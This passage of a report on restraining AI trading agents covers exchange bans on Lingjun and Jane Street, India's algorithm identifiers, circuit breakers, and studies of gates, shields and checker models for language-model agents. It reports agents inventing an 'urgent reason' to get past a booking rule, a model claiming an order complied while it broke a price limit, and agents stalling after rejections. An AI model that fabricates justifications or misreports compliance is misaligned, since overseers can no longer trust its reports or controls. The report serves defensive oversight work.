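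Keeping inside information away from the agent protects better than trying to catch improper trades. US rules allow an insider to delegate trading to someone who has no inside information, as long as the insider has no further influence over the trades. UK law has no equivalent safe harbour, but the same separation reduces the risk. The AI assistant a finance director uses at work may have access to board papers and forecasts. Using a different AI product for her investments does not help if the two share a memory, a password or a data store. Even complete separation cannot stop her from changing the investment agent's instructions because of what she knows.

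## Regulators' bans on a firm, an algorithm or a whole market

An employer can't block an order that an employee's own agent sends through an outside broker, but the exchange that receives it can. Exchanges and regulators can also ban a firm that will not stop itself. China and India have each shut a large algorithmic trading firm out of their markets. India has also built a way to stop a single algorithm, and the Bank of England has asked whether faulty AI models could justify stopping a whole market. Regulators can impose a wider ban while knowing less about who is at fault, but it stops more lawful trading.

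### Lingjun's three-day ban

Lingjun Investment, a Chinese quant fund manager, relies on mathematical models and automated trading. On 19 February 2024, its programs sold 1.372 billion yuan (about $190 million) of shares in Shenzhen in the first 42 seconds of trading, according to the Shenzhen Stock Exchange (2024). The exchange's main index fell rapidly during the sales. Across Shenzhen and Shanghai, Lingjun sold about 2.57 billion yuan of shares within a minute.

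On Tuesday both exchanges barred Lingjun from buying or selling until 22 February (Xue and Zhen, 2024, *China restricts quant fund Lingjun in effort to boost market*). The Shenzhen exchange based its decision on the size and speed of the orders and the fall in the index, and classed the orders as "abnormal trading" under its rules. It did not allege that Lingjun meant to move prices. It had already sent the firm written warnings that year about similar trading.

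The ban applied to Lingjun's securities accounts, so the exchange didn't need to know which algorithm had placed the orders. But it came a day after the selling had ended, so it worked as a punishment and a warning. To stop the sales as they happened, the exchange would have had to recognise them within seconds, while Lingjun was selling about 33 million yuan of shares per second. The exchange announced no exemption for reducing positions, so Lingjun could not have sold shares to limit its losses if prices had fallen that week.

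The exchange's statement did not mention a right of appeal, and a three-day ban would probably expire before anyone could hear an appeal. Lingjun did not contest the ban in public. It apologised and promised to improve its trading models, according to the South China Morning Post's *Deeply sorry China hedge fund apologises after trading ban* (2024). Like the SEC in 2008, the exchanges acted under pressure to calm a falling market. Xue and Zhen describe the ban as part of a wider effort to revive confidence. Both exchanges soon promised closer supervision of quant trading, according to Caixin Global's *China Quant Funds in Firing Line Over Stock Market Volatility* (2024).

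### SEBI's order against Jane Street

India's securities regulator, SEBI, built a much more detailed case against Jane Street, a US firm that trades with its own money. The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) sent SEBI's 105-page order to all its brokers under the title *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

The case concerns options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. These options gain or lose value as the index moves, and trade in far larger amounts than the shares. On 17 January 2024, when one set expired, options turnover was 353 times turnover in the 12 shares, after adjusting for how strongly each option responds to the index. A firm could therefore lose a little by pushing up the shares and gain much more on options. SEBI alleged that Jane Street bought the shares and their futures to hold up the index while building options positions that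 would profit when it fell. It also alleged that on other days the firm traded heavily near the close to move the index in favour of its options.

SEBI found that Jane Street had made 433 billion rupees on index options between January 2023 and March 2025 and lost 77 billion on shares and futures. The regulator stressed that profits do not prove wrongdoing and used them only to choose which days to examine. It concluded that the firm appeared to have manipulated the market on at least 21 days.

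In February 2025 NSE, on SEBI's instructions, warned Jane Street to avoid very large options positions and certain trading patterns. SEBI concluded that the firm had resumed such trading in May, and on 3 July it issued an interim order without hearing Jane Street first. To act without a hearing, SEBI had to show that there was an apparent breach, that waiting risked irreparable harm, and that the case for acting outweighed the harm to the firm. It argued, among other things, that Jane Street could move its profits out of India before the investigation ended.

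SEBI's order barred four Jane Street companies from trading and impounded 48.4 billion rupees (about $567 million) of alleged unlawful gains. NSE told its brokers the same day, giving each company's name and tax number. The tax numbers spared brokers the guesswork over names that firms had faced in the Chinese telecoms case. SEBI also ordered banks and the institutions that hold securities to block withdrawals, so enforcement did not depend only on brokers seeing the notice.

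Jane Street could close existing derivatives positions within three months or by the contracts' expiry, whichever came first. A broker's order checks therefore had to allow the firm's closing orders in derivatives and block all its other orders.

The bar would end once Jane Street had paid the impounded sum into an account under SEBI's control. SEBI accepted that the damage from a long ban might be irreparable if it later cleared the firm. SEBI's *Update on Interim Order Compliance by Jane Street* (2025), published on 14 July, reported that Jane Street had paid without giving up its legal rights. A week later, SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) confirmed that the trading bar, which had lasted 18 days, had lapsed.

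SEBI left in force a new rule that forbids Jane Street to trade in any of the patterns "identified or alluded to" in the order, but did not require the firm to show that it had changed its algorithms. No automated check could enforce wording that vague, so SEBI told the exchanges to monitor the firm's trading. In effect, a rule that needed human judgement replaced a ban that software could apply. The rule had little trading to cover at first, because in September 2025 Jane Street was still choosing not to trade in India, according to Republic World's *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (2025).

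### Jane Street's appeal

Jane Street denies manipulating the market. It repeated the denial in October 2026 before the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026).

Jane Street's defence relies on two earlier reviews, one by NSE in November 2024 and one by SEBI's surveillance department that December. Both reportedly found no evidence that the firm's trades had moved the index to benefit its options. According to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, NSE's review covered 16 of the 27 months that SEBI later examined, and the department's covered 17. Jane Street's lawyer asked why SEBI had set these findings aside and started again, allegedly after a complaint from a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates. The chronology in SEBI's order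 gives the date of NSE's report but not its conclusion.

The reviews weaken the argument that the breach was obvious enough to justify a ban without a hearing. They don't clear Jane Street, because they left out at least ten months of the period and came before the May 2025 trades.

So far the appeal has been about access to documents. Jane Street wants SEBI's correspondence with NSE and order logs showing the other party, time, price and quantity of each trade. SEBI replied that it had shared everything it relied on and that the other parties were irrelevant because it did not allege collusion, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*.

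Jane Street appealed in September 2025, and the tribunal told SEBI to postpone the hearing it must hold before it can confirm the order. In January 2026 Jane Street asked for more time to study SEBI's response, according to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026). By then the SEBI official who had signed the order had left office. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal finished hearing the dispute over documents and reserved its decision.

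More than 15 months after the ban, nobody had ruled on whether the trades were manipulation. Jane Street caused some of the delay. But its appeal could not have protected it from the trading ban, which ended six weeks before the appeal began. The condition for lifting the ban mattered more, and it allowed Jane Street to return without admitting anything.

### India's identifiers for algorithms

The bans on Lingjun and Jane Street stopped whole firms. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) introduced a more selective method for private investors. Every order that an algorithm sends through a broker's programming interface must carry an identifier from the exchange, and the exchange must be able to use a kill switch on all orders with a given identifier. EU law likewise requires trading venues to be able to identify the algorithm behind an order, using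 flags that their members supply.

A broker needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers and for each change to one. If an outside company supplies the algorithm, that company acts as the broker's agent, and the broker is responsible for its orders. SEBI does not regulate these suppliers directly. According to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), most algorithms must run on the broker's servers, so the broker can shut down the program as well as reject its orders. "Tech-savvy" clients who write their own algorithms may run them elsewhere, from a fixed internet address.

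How precisely an exchange can aim its kill switch depends on who supplied the algorithm and how fast it trades. Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading* and Zerodha's *A comprehensive overview of NSE’s circular* (2025), from one of India's brokers, set out the categories:

| Algorithm | Identifier | What blocking the identifier would stop |
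|---|---|---|
| Broker's own | Unique | That algorithm, for all the broker's clients |
| Outside supplier's | Unique, and usable across brokers | That algorithm at every broker |
| Client's own, above 10 orders a second | Unique | That client's algorithm |
| Client's own, up to 10 orders a second | Generic | Every unregistered algorithm that shares the identifier |

Clients' own unregistered algorithms are the main gap. At ten orders a second, one of these algorithms could send 36,000 an hour, enough to do real damage in a thinly traded share. To stop only that algorithm, an exchange would have to go through the broker, which can recognise the client by access key and internet address. In November 2026 NSE warned brokers against classing ordinary clients as tech-savvy, according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026). A client classed this way could run an algorithm outside the broker's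 servers, perhaps without registering it.

The tag also has to be accurate. Since August 2025, under NSE's *Pre-Trade risk controls* (2025), the exchange has rejected orders marked as algorithmic that lack an identifier and orders marked as non-algorithmic that have one. An algorithm's order would still pass this check if the broker marked it as non-algorithmic and omitted the identifier, so SEBI requires exchanges to inspect whether brokers can distinguish algorithmic orders from others.

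SEBI has stricter rules for "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user cannot see. The supplier must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on each algorithm, and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. An agent built on a language model would probably count as a black box. SEBI does not specify whether an AI company's update to the underlying model counts as a change of logic. If it does, the updated agent would need a new registration, and an exchange that had blocked the old identifier would have to make sure the agent did not return under a new one.

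The start date moved from August to October 2025 because brokers and suppliers asked for more time. SEBI (2025) then set a series of deadlines, the last of which made the whole framework binding on every broker from 1 April 2026. Brokers that missed the earlier deadlines could not take on new retail clients for this kind of trading from 5 January 2026. According to Business Standard's *Planning to use algo trading?*, major brokers were still preparing to offer algorithms to private investors after the April start.

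BSE, India's other main stock exchange, gives brokers a kill switch for individual identifiers and updated the screen for operating it in April 2026, according to the summary *Safer participation of retail investors in algorithmic trading* (2026). It is unclear whether any exchange or broker has used such a switch on a faulty algorithm. SEBI calls the switch the last defence against a malfunction and expects it to trip automatically under preset conditions, but its circular does not specify those conditions, whether the switch cancels resting orders, or how a supplier could contest a stop.

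### Circuit breakers for the whole market

US exchanges already have circuit breakers that halt trading in all shares. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, trading ends for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the normal close. The circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

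An exchange can trigger a circuit breaker without evidence about anyone's conduct. It stops matching orders when a price move reaches a set threshold, so the halt affects every agent, whether or not its owner knows about it. Traders don't need to appeal against a 15-minute halt because it applies to everyone and ends automatically.

A market-wide halt begins only after prices have fallen a long way, so a faulty algorithm can cause serious losses without triggering one. The 4% fall in European shares during Citigroup's mistaken sales was well short of the first US threshold.

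### The Bank of England's question

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, worried in a speech on 30 June 2026 that AI agents might respond similarly to the same trigger and make a fall in prices worse. She said research could explore whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*).

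Breeden was raising a research question and did not propose a rule. Some press reports made the idea sound more advanced. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* opened by saying the Bank was exploring their use, and Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, listed them among measures under consideration. Seers had better grounds for seeing a possible change of approach. Regulators had insisted for years that existing rules were enough, but Breeden said those rules were not designed for autonomous agents and that having a person approve everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic. She also said that trading firms, for now, mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

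The Bank is running experiments with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In Project Logos, they place language-model agents in a simulated market to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once. Breeden said the work could also explore whether markets that use such agents are resilient, and whether designers could build public policy aims into an agent's objectives.

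Breeden reported no results from the simulations. She noted evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing than in real use, so a model that trades steadily in a simulated crash might not do so in a real one.

On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. According to Seers, the FSB called for tighter safeguards against the risks of AI agents, which it considered a distinct challenge for human oversight. The FSB's recommendations do not bind firms, so national authorities would still have to write any duty to stop an agent into their own rules.

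### Would an AI stop work?

The argument for a market-wide stop is that each firm's controls check only that firm's orders. Suppose 200 funds use agents built on the same language model, and the model misreads a news report. Each agent sells £20 million of shares, which is within its fund's limits, so the controls let the orders through. Together the agents sell £4 billion, but only an exchange or a regulator could see that total. Citigroup's basket got past the limits on single orders in a similar way.

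But a circuit breaker would already halt trading if the selling pushed the index down far enough, whatever the cause. A separate AI stop is worth having only if it can act sooner or stop fewer people, and both are difficult.

To act sooner, someone has to recognise a fault before prices have fallen far. This is difficult because orders do not show the reasons behind them, and 200 agents that sell at once may all be reacting correctly to bad news. In the Jane Street case, SEBI's own departments had months to interpret the trades and still reportedly reached different conclusions about trading in the same period, whereas an automatic detector would have only seconds. US share markets are open for about 98,000 minutes a year. If a detector checked once a minute and raised a false alarm only once in 10,000 checks, it would still halt the market by mistake about ten times a year.

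A halt also blocks people who need to trade. An options market maker that has sold puts may need to sell shares as prices fall. If the exchange halts the shares while related contracts keep trading elsewhere, the market maker's exposure grows and it can't hedge. SEBI reduced this problem for Jane Street by letting the firm close its derivatives positions. This exception works for a single firm because others can take the opposite side, but it can't work for a whole market, where an investor who sells shares to reduce a holding usually needs a buyer willing to increase one.

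Traders may also rush to sell before an expected halt. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading when a leading share index moved 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The regulator suspended it after four days. On two of those days, prices fell to the first threshold and then, within minutes of trading resuming, to the second. Many people blamed investors who sold early for fear of being locked in, though share prices were already weak and nobody can know how far they would have fallen without the circuit breaker. The gap between the two thresholds was also much narrower than in the United States. Trading agents could make such a rush faster, because they can calculate exactly how close the market is to a published threshold. Keeping the threshold secret would make this harder, but firms could not plan for a halt.

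A narrower halt looks more promising. If orders carried a tag for the underlying AI model, an exchange could add up the selling from each model and halt only the agents using the faulty one. India's identifiers don't allow this, because two funds can use the same model in algorithms registered under different identifiers. A selective halt could also backfire if the same model's agents were supplying many of the buy orders. The 2008 short-selling ban may have raised trading costs in a similar way, by shutting out algorithmic traders.

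Even after a well-timed halt, the faulty agents could start selling again as soon as the market reopened if nobody had changed them. Each firm would have 15 minutes to find out which of its agents use the model and either ban them or give them a new rule. At Interactive Brokers, a new restriction alone can take that long to come into force.

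## Language-model trading agents: stating a rule compared with blocking the order

A firm with 15 minutes to change how its language-model agents trade can add a new rule to their written instructions, check their orders against the rule at a gate, or retrain the model. In simulated trading in 2026, written rules reduced breaches but did not eliminate them. Gates stopped the breaches that could be identified by computation, but they also reduced lawful trading somewhat.

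### Instructions, gate or retraining

| | Text in the instructions | Gate | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | At the agent's next decision | At the agent's next order | After training and testing |
| Certainty | Fewer breaches | No breaches, if the gate can compute the rule and sees every order | Fewer breaches |
| Side effects | The agent may trade less or misapply the rule | The gate may reject lawful orders, and the agent may retry or stall | Other behaviour may change too |
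| To lift it | Delete the text | Delete the entry | Restore the earlier model or train again |

A ban given to an agent as text can take effect after a short delay. If the agent makes one decision a minute, it does not read a ban added just after a decision until almost a minute later.

Retraining is too slow for an emergency. During training, some methods build formal rules into an agent's policy, its learned way of choosing actions. *Follow the STARs* (2025) points out that these methods must repeat this work whenever the objectives or conditions change. A three-day ban like Lingjun's might expire before the new model was ready. A bank that rents its model from an AI company may not be able to retrain it.

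### How a shield works

Computer scientists call software that checks a learned agent's actions a *shield*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. The shield in the paper intervenes only to enforce a formal safety rule. It relies on the agent's inputs and outputs, so its designer doesn't need to understand how the agent makes decisions.

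Let *s* be the current state, which for a trading agent includes prices, holdings, open orders and the time. Let *a* be the action the agent proposes, and *A*(*s*) the set of actions permitted in that state. The shield then works as follows:

```
shield(s, a) = a                         if a is in A(s)

             = reject a, or replace it
               with another action
               from A(s)                 otherwise
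```

Suppose that at 10:39 an agent may buy the brewer's shares, buy a rival brewer's shares, cancel an order or wait. At 10:40 the compliance officer's ban removes the first option. The permitted set shrinks from *A*(*s*) to *A*(*s*) ∩ *B*, where *B* contains every action except orders in the brewer's shares. The ban doesn't change the model, so nobody has to retrain it.

A shield can also act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions. This would prevent wasted attempts at banned orders, but if the ban is confidential, it would reveal the restricted list to the agent.

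Some rules require the shield to plan ahead. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Likewise, if a rule forbids holding a share overnight, buying one a second before the close makes a breach almost certain. *A*(*s*) must therefore exclude actions that make a breach unavoidable as well as those that are breaches themselves.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose an existing rule requires the bank to end each day without any of the brewer's shares, and the officer's ban forbids selling them. By 10:42 the bank holds 4,000 shares, so it can't satisfy both rules. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) combine rules by keeping only the actions that all of them permit, then removing any that would lead to a dead end. This works only if the system isn't already in a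 dead end. For a robot exploring unfamiliar ground, they solve this problem by treating everything beyond its sensors' range as unsafe. An equally cautious trading firm couldn't hold anything that a future ban might stop it from selling, so in practice a person has to decide which rule takes priority.

The method is fast because it does most of the computation in advance. Twenty rules can be combined in more than a million ways, but engineers prepare only 20 shields, which the software combines as needed. In robot simulations, preparation took a few minutes and each adjustment took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. This approach suits a restricted list because every entry applies the same rule to a different security. The method can't enforce a rule for which no shield was prepared.

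A shield that replaces actions also needs a way to choose the replacement, which Corsi and colleagues describe as an open problem. Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, propose a gate for cryptocurrency trading that can allow an order, block it, or limit it by substituting the nearest permitted order. If an agent asks to trade with ten times its own money and the cap is three times, the gate reduces the order to three times.

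Substituting the nearest permitted order makes sense when a rule limits an amount, but not when it bans trading in a particular company. The permitted order most similar to buying the brewer may be buying its rival, which nobody chose to do. Even reducing an order's size is risky when another order is meant to offset it, as Citigroup's unmatched purchase in 2018 showed. A gate should therefore enforce a ban by rejecting the order.

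### What the agent does after a rejection

An agent whose order is rejected still has its original goal, but one fewer way to reach it. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes what agents did after being blocked in simulated office tasks such as booking flights and installing software. In one test, a second language model checked each step an agent took to book a flight. The checker misread the company's manual and blocked 50 steps in a row, including harmless searches. The agent kept repeating the same three searches until the test ended.

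Another task was to book a business-class flight, which the manual allowed only for an urgent reason. One rule-based guard blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. Without a guard, the booking system itself refused the request and mentioned the exception for urgent business. Agents often responded by inventing an urgent reason.

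A trading agent might do the same if a rejection message revealed that short sales were allowed only for hedging, resending the order labelled as a hedge. Anand and colleagues' shield accepts an urgent reason only if the user's original request stated one. A trading gate should similarly use a source the agent cannot edit, such as the firm's position records, to check whether an exception applies.

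An agent can also lose money by stalling. A market-making agent that spends its next ten decisions resubmitting a banned order may neglect to hedge its other positions. MENTOR avoids this by returning a permitted next step with each rejection. In trading, that step could simply be "continue with other securities".

The agent may also buy a close substitute, much as investors could use options to bet against banks during the 2008 short-selling ban. This can happen even if the agent isn't looking for a loophole. If it picks the most promising action from *A*(*s*) and a ban removes that action, it will pick the next most promising one, which may well be buying a rival's stock or an option on the same share.

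### A one-sentence reminder compared with a gate

Nandi and colleagues compared stating a rule in text with blocking orders that break it. They ran 1,440 simulated trading sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 minutes. Once a minute, the model received the market's current buy and sell orders, its own orders and trades, and the reason any order was rejected, then replied with new orders.

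In half the sessions, the model had to buy 40 lots (units of the simulated security) cheaply. In the other half, it acted as a market maker and could hold no more than 30 lots. In some sessions the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct, and in some sessions there was a gate between the model and the market. Surveillance software then looked for suspicious patterns, such as large orders cancelled soon after a trade on the other side.

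The buying task produced no alerts, with or without a gate. In market making, every alert was a self-trade, in which the model's new order traded against its own resting order. The table compares sessions without a gate to sessions with the strictest gate. The last column gives the smaller of lots bought and lots sold, a rough measure of how much market making the model did.

| Model and instructions | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Average lots both bought and sold |
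|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | No | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | Yes | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | No | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | Yes | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | No | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | Yes | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | No | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, with reminder | Yes | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The reminder considerably reduced Sonnet's trading with itself, with no detectable loss of trading overall. Haiku rarely traded with itself, and the same reminder brought it no detectable benefit but reduced its trading by 2.8 lots a session. Adding the same line to the instructions of several different agents can therefore produce different results in each, including side effects in agents that had no problem to fix.

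The gate reduced Sonnet's trading by about 15%, averaged over sessions with and without the reminder. Most of this reduction probably had nothing to do with self-trades, since 63 of the gate's 89 rejections enforced a limit on how many price levels the model could quote at once and only 16 prevented a self-trade. A gate that blocked only self-trades would also have brought the alerts to zero, probably while reducing trading much less.

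These results come from two models made by one company, one wording of the reminder, and only 30 Sonnet sessions in each row. The researchers also excluded 7 to 8% of sessions from their paired comparisons because the software could not read a model's reply. The evidence that text works differently on different models is therefore stronger than the evidence for any individual percentage.

### Why the gate produced zero alerts

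The gate rejected any order that would have traded against the account's own resting order. The surveillance software raised a self-trade alert when the same account was on both sides of a trade. No order that passed the gate could produce such a trade, so the alert count had to be zero whatever the model did.

Nandi and colleagues prove a similar result for large orders. Their strictest gate rejects any order that would bring the account's total waiting orders on one side of the market above *m* times the amount normally available at the best price. One of the alerts requires a group of orders totalling at least *k* times that amount. When the gate accepts the last order in such a group, the total is at most *m* times the normal amount, and it can then only shrink as orders trade or the agent cancels them, so the alert can never occur if *m* is less than *k*. In the experiment, *m* was 2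 and *k* was 3, so with 10 lots normally available, the gate allowed at most 20 and the alert required at least 30.

Zero alerts therefore show that the gate works, but not whether the agent is following the rule. To find that out, a firm has to count the orders the agent attempted. Sonnet's 16 rejected self-trades show that it kept attempting trades that the gate blocked. If someone removed the gate because the alerts had stopped, the self-trades would probably return.

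### An agent that cited a limit and broke it

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined how well newer models follow written trading rules when a gate records every breach they attempt. In each session, the model started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten simulated days. The researchers used five sets of rules, three of them loosely based on US, mainland Chinese and Hong Kong markets. They also varied the model's goal and whether its instructions called it conservative or aggressive. To test limits on daily price moves, they made the price rise by about 15% on day 4 and fall by about 15% on day 7.

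| Model | Orders rejected | Orders that broke a market rule | Decisions that led to a trade | Sessions with no orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 8.0% | 15.6% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 11.5% | 38.0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 26.2% | 17.2% |

The first column also includes orders rejected for practical reasons, such as a lack of cash. A fourth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, has no comparable figure because it left too many sessions unfinished. Astra's rejection rate is low partly because a session with no orders counts as having no rejections. When instructed to be conservative, Astra placed no orders in 85% of its sessions.

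The rest of the instructions also seems to affect how well a model follows the rules. When the instructions called Astra aggressive, the gate rejected 14.6% of its orders, compared with 3.2% when they called it conservative. All three models had more orders rejected when their only goal was maximum profit than when the goal was good returns within the rules. These comparisons used different price paths, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. Still, a compliance officer who adds a rule to an agent's instructions should read the existing instructions too.

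An earlier model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave the clearest example of stating a rule without following it. The Chinese rules limited price moves to 10% from the previous close of $102.30, so the highest permitted price was $112.53, but the stock had jumped to $118.10. The model wrote that the 15.4% rise was far above the 10% limit. It still placed an order to sell 900 shares at $118.10 and wrote that the order complied with every rule, but the gate rejected it.

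The gate also flagged a second breach, which was less clearly the model's fault. The rules forbade selling shares on the day of purchase, and 100 of the 900 had been bought that day. The prompt didn't include purchase dates, so the model lacked the information it needed to apply this rule.

Written rules still roughly halved the share of orders that broke a market rule. In tests with the same DeepSeek model, the share was 10.0% when the instructions included the rules and 21.7% when the researchers left them out.

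### Asking a second model to check

Luo and colleagues also tested language models as checkers. They took 256 orders from the DeepSeek model, half of which the gate had rejected, and asked four other models whether each order should go through. Given the rules, the order and the account's position, Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 rejected orders. When the researchers also gave it DeepSeek's explanation, it approved 19. When they added an instruction to check the explanation against each relevant figure, it approved 2. It never rejected a good order in these three tests.

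The other three models showed no clear effect from either change, so the explanation may mislead only some checkers. Still, withholding it is easy for a firm and has no downside. None of the checkers approved an order that broke the price limit or the resale rule. Their mistakes all concerned cash, holdings or borrowing limits, which a gate can compute exactly, so a firm has little reason to use a language model for those checks.

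### Which rules a gate can decide

Alshiekh and colleagues define a safety rule as one requiring that "something bad should never happen". Anyone with the full record can identify the exact moment such a rule is broken, so a gate can reject the order that would break it. This doesn't hold for rules about motives or for duties to act.

| Rule | Can a gate decide it? | What the gate needs |
|---|---|---|
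| Do not buy the brewer | Yes | The security's code |
| Send no order above 5,000 shares | Yes | The order |
| Hold no more than 2% of any company | Yes | An up-to-date position |
| Do not buy a company until compliance has cleared it | Yes | A record of clearances |
| Do not place orders you mean to cancel | No | The agent's purpose |
| Sell the holding by 3 p.m. | No | An order that nobody has sent |

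The clearance rule depends on the order of events, which is MENTOR's speciality. It writes such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. In that notation, the clearance rule for a company *x* is:

¬buy(*x*) **W** cleared(*x*)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and **W** means roughly "until", so the agent may not buy *x* until compliance clears it, even if that never happens. MENTOR tracks each *x* separately, so clearing the brewer would not permit a purchase of the airline. It also checks the details of each action, such as the class of a flight, against limits that can depend on what has happened so far.

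A gate can only approximate a rule about intent. Someone who places orders intending to cancel them will cancel a lot, so Nandi and colleagues' gate stops accepting orders from an account that has cancelled more than 90% of its recent orders, provided there are at least 20. But market makers also cancel constantly as prices move. In a separate test that used simple trading programs instead of language models, the gate's controls reduced a large, legitimate market maker's volume by about 9%, mainly because of this check.

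A firm can instead review the trades afterwards. Luo and colleagues asked language models to pick out manipulative trades from synthetic records. Claude Fable found about 75% of them, and about 75% of the trades it flagged were manipulative. A simple statistical classifier scored about 90% on both measures after training on 900 labelled examples. If the firm introduced the rule only that morning, it has no examples to train a classifier on, so a language model or a person has to do the review.

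Duties to act are harder still, because an agent can breach one by doing nothing. MENTOR keeps a list of unfulfilled obligations, reminds the agent of them after each step, and blocks it from declaring the task finished while any remain. With this and MENTOR's other checks, GPT-5.4 mini completed 77% of one set of workplace tasks correctly in all five attempts, up from 62%. On a set of retail tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26%.

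In those tests MENTOR stopped refusing after 25 steps, even if the agent still had work to do. Refusing would be even less effective in trading, where an agent may run all day and never declare itself finished. If the agent hasn't sold the holding by 3 p.m., the gate has no order to reject. A firm should give a duty like this to a trader or an execution algorithm that can place the sale, and use the gate to stop the agent from buying the shares back.

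Someone must also translate the rule into a form that software can check. MENTOR has one language model draft the formal version while another writes examples of permitted and forbidden behaviour, and software compares the two. Agreement is evidence that the translation is right, but not proof, because both models could misread an ambiguous rule in the same way. For example, the ban on buying a company's shares in the two days before the bank publishes research on it could refer to calendar days or trading days. If the bank publishes on a Monday, a programmer who counts calendar days will block purchases on Saturday and Sunday, when the market is closed, and allow them on Friday.

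A correct rule can also become wrong when conditions change. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a fixed shield may then block useful actions or keep the agent from finishing its task. It proposes software that detects the problem and repairs the rule while the system runs, loosening it only where necessary. That may suit a robot, but a compliance ban is meant to block actions even when they are useful to the agent. Software that loosened the ban for that reason would be overruling the officer, as would an agent that edited its own rules.

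### A rule that arrives in mid-session

Neither trading experiment tested a rule that arrives while the agent is already trading, which is the problem the officer faces. Nandi and colleagues set the reminder and the gate before each session began. Luo and colleagues also fixed the rules for the whole session, and repeated them in every prompt without any record of the model's earlier messages. Agents in both experiments never had to abandon a plan because of a new instruction. A real agent might have hours of notes about why the brewer is a good investment, and these experiments cannot show whether one added line would outweigh them.

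Both simulators also had only one security, so an agent could not respond to a ban by buying a substitute. A better test would offer several related securities and introduce the ban at a random moment, as a written rule in some sessions and as a block at the order gate in others. Researchers could then count the agent's later attempts to place banned orders, its purchases of substitutes, and the resting orders it left in place.

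Resting orders matter because part of the gate's guarantee holds only if the gate has checked every order from the start. If Nandi and colleagues' gate came into force at 10:40, self-trades would still be impossible, because the gate compares each new order with everything the account already has in the market. But the guarantee about large orders would fail. Suppose that at 10:39, before the gate was in force, the agent had placed two buy orders of 15 lots each near the best price, in a market where 10 lots is normal. If the agent then sold a few lots at 10:40 and the officer had the two buy orders cancelled at 10:41, the surveillance software would raise an alert, because large orders cancelled soon after a trade on the other side match its pattern for manipulation. The firm would need a record showing that the officer had decided to cancel them.

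## AllPath: changing the rules of a trading agent while it runs

AllPath is a language-model agent whose trading rules changed 113 times while it ran from 11 August to 2 October 2026. It traded simulated money at real market prices. Zhang operated it alone and wrote the paper about it with Li. Unlike the experiments by Nandi and Luo, AllPath's history shows how long a person takes to approve a rule change while the agent is running, and how a change can fail to take effect.

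### Strategies as rule files

AllPath keeps each strategy in a file with a version number, a written argument for the investment, and rules such as "sell if the price falls below $140". During the day, a conventional program called the watcher compares the rules with prices and holdings and creates an order when a rule's conditions are met. Each night the language model reviews the day's trading and may propose a new version of a file, but it can't place orders during this review. Zhang could also ask for changes in a chat with the agent, which then drafted them.

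Two fields in the file control how much the agent can do alone. The status field determines whether the watcher monitors the strategy. The authorisation field determines whether the strategy's stock orders wait for Zhang's approval or go straight to the broker after passing the gate. Only Zhang can start or pause a strategy or change the account-wide limits.

The watcher applies a new rule in such a file exactly, as long as it can compute the rule's conditions.

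### Checks on a rule change

Code checks each proposal when the agent makes it and again just before it takes effect:

| Check | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The current file is identical to the one the proposal started from | An old proposal undoes a newer change |
| The version number rises | Two different sets of rules carry the same number |
| The authorisation field is unchanged | The agent lets its own orders skip approval |
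| The status field is unchanged | The agent restarts a strategy that a person has paused |

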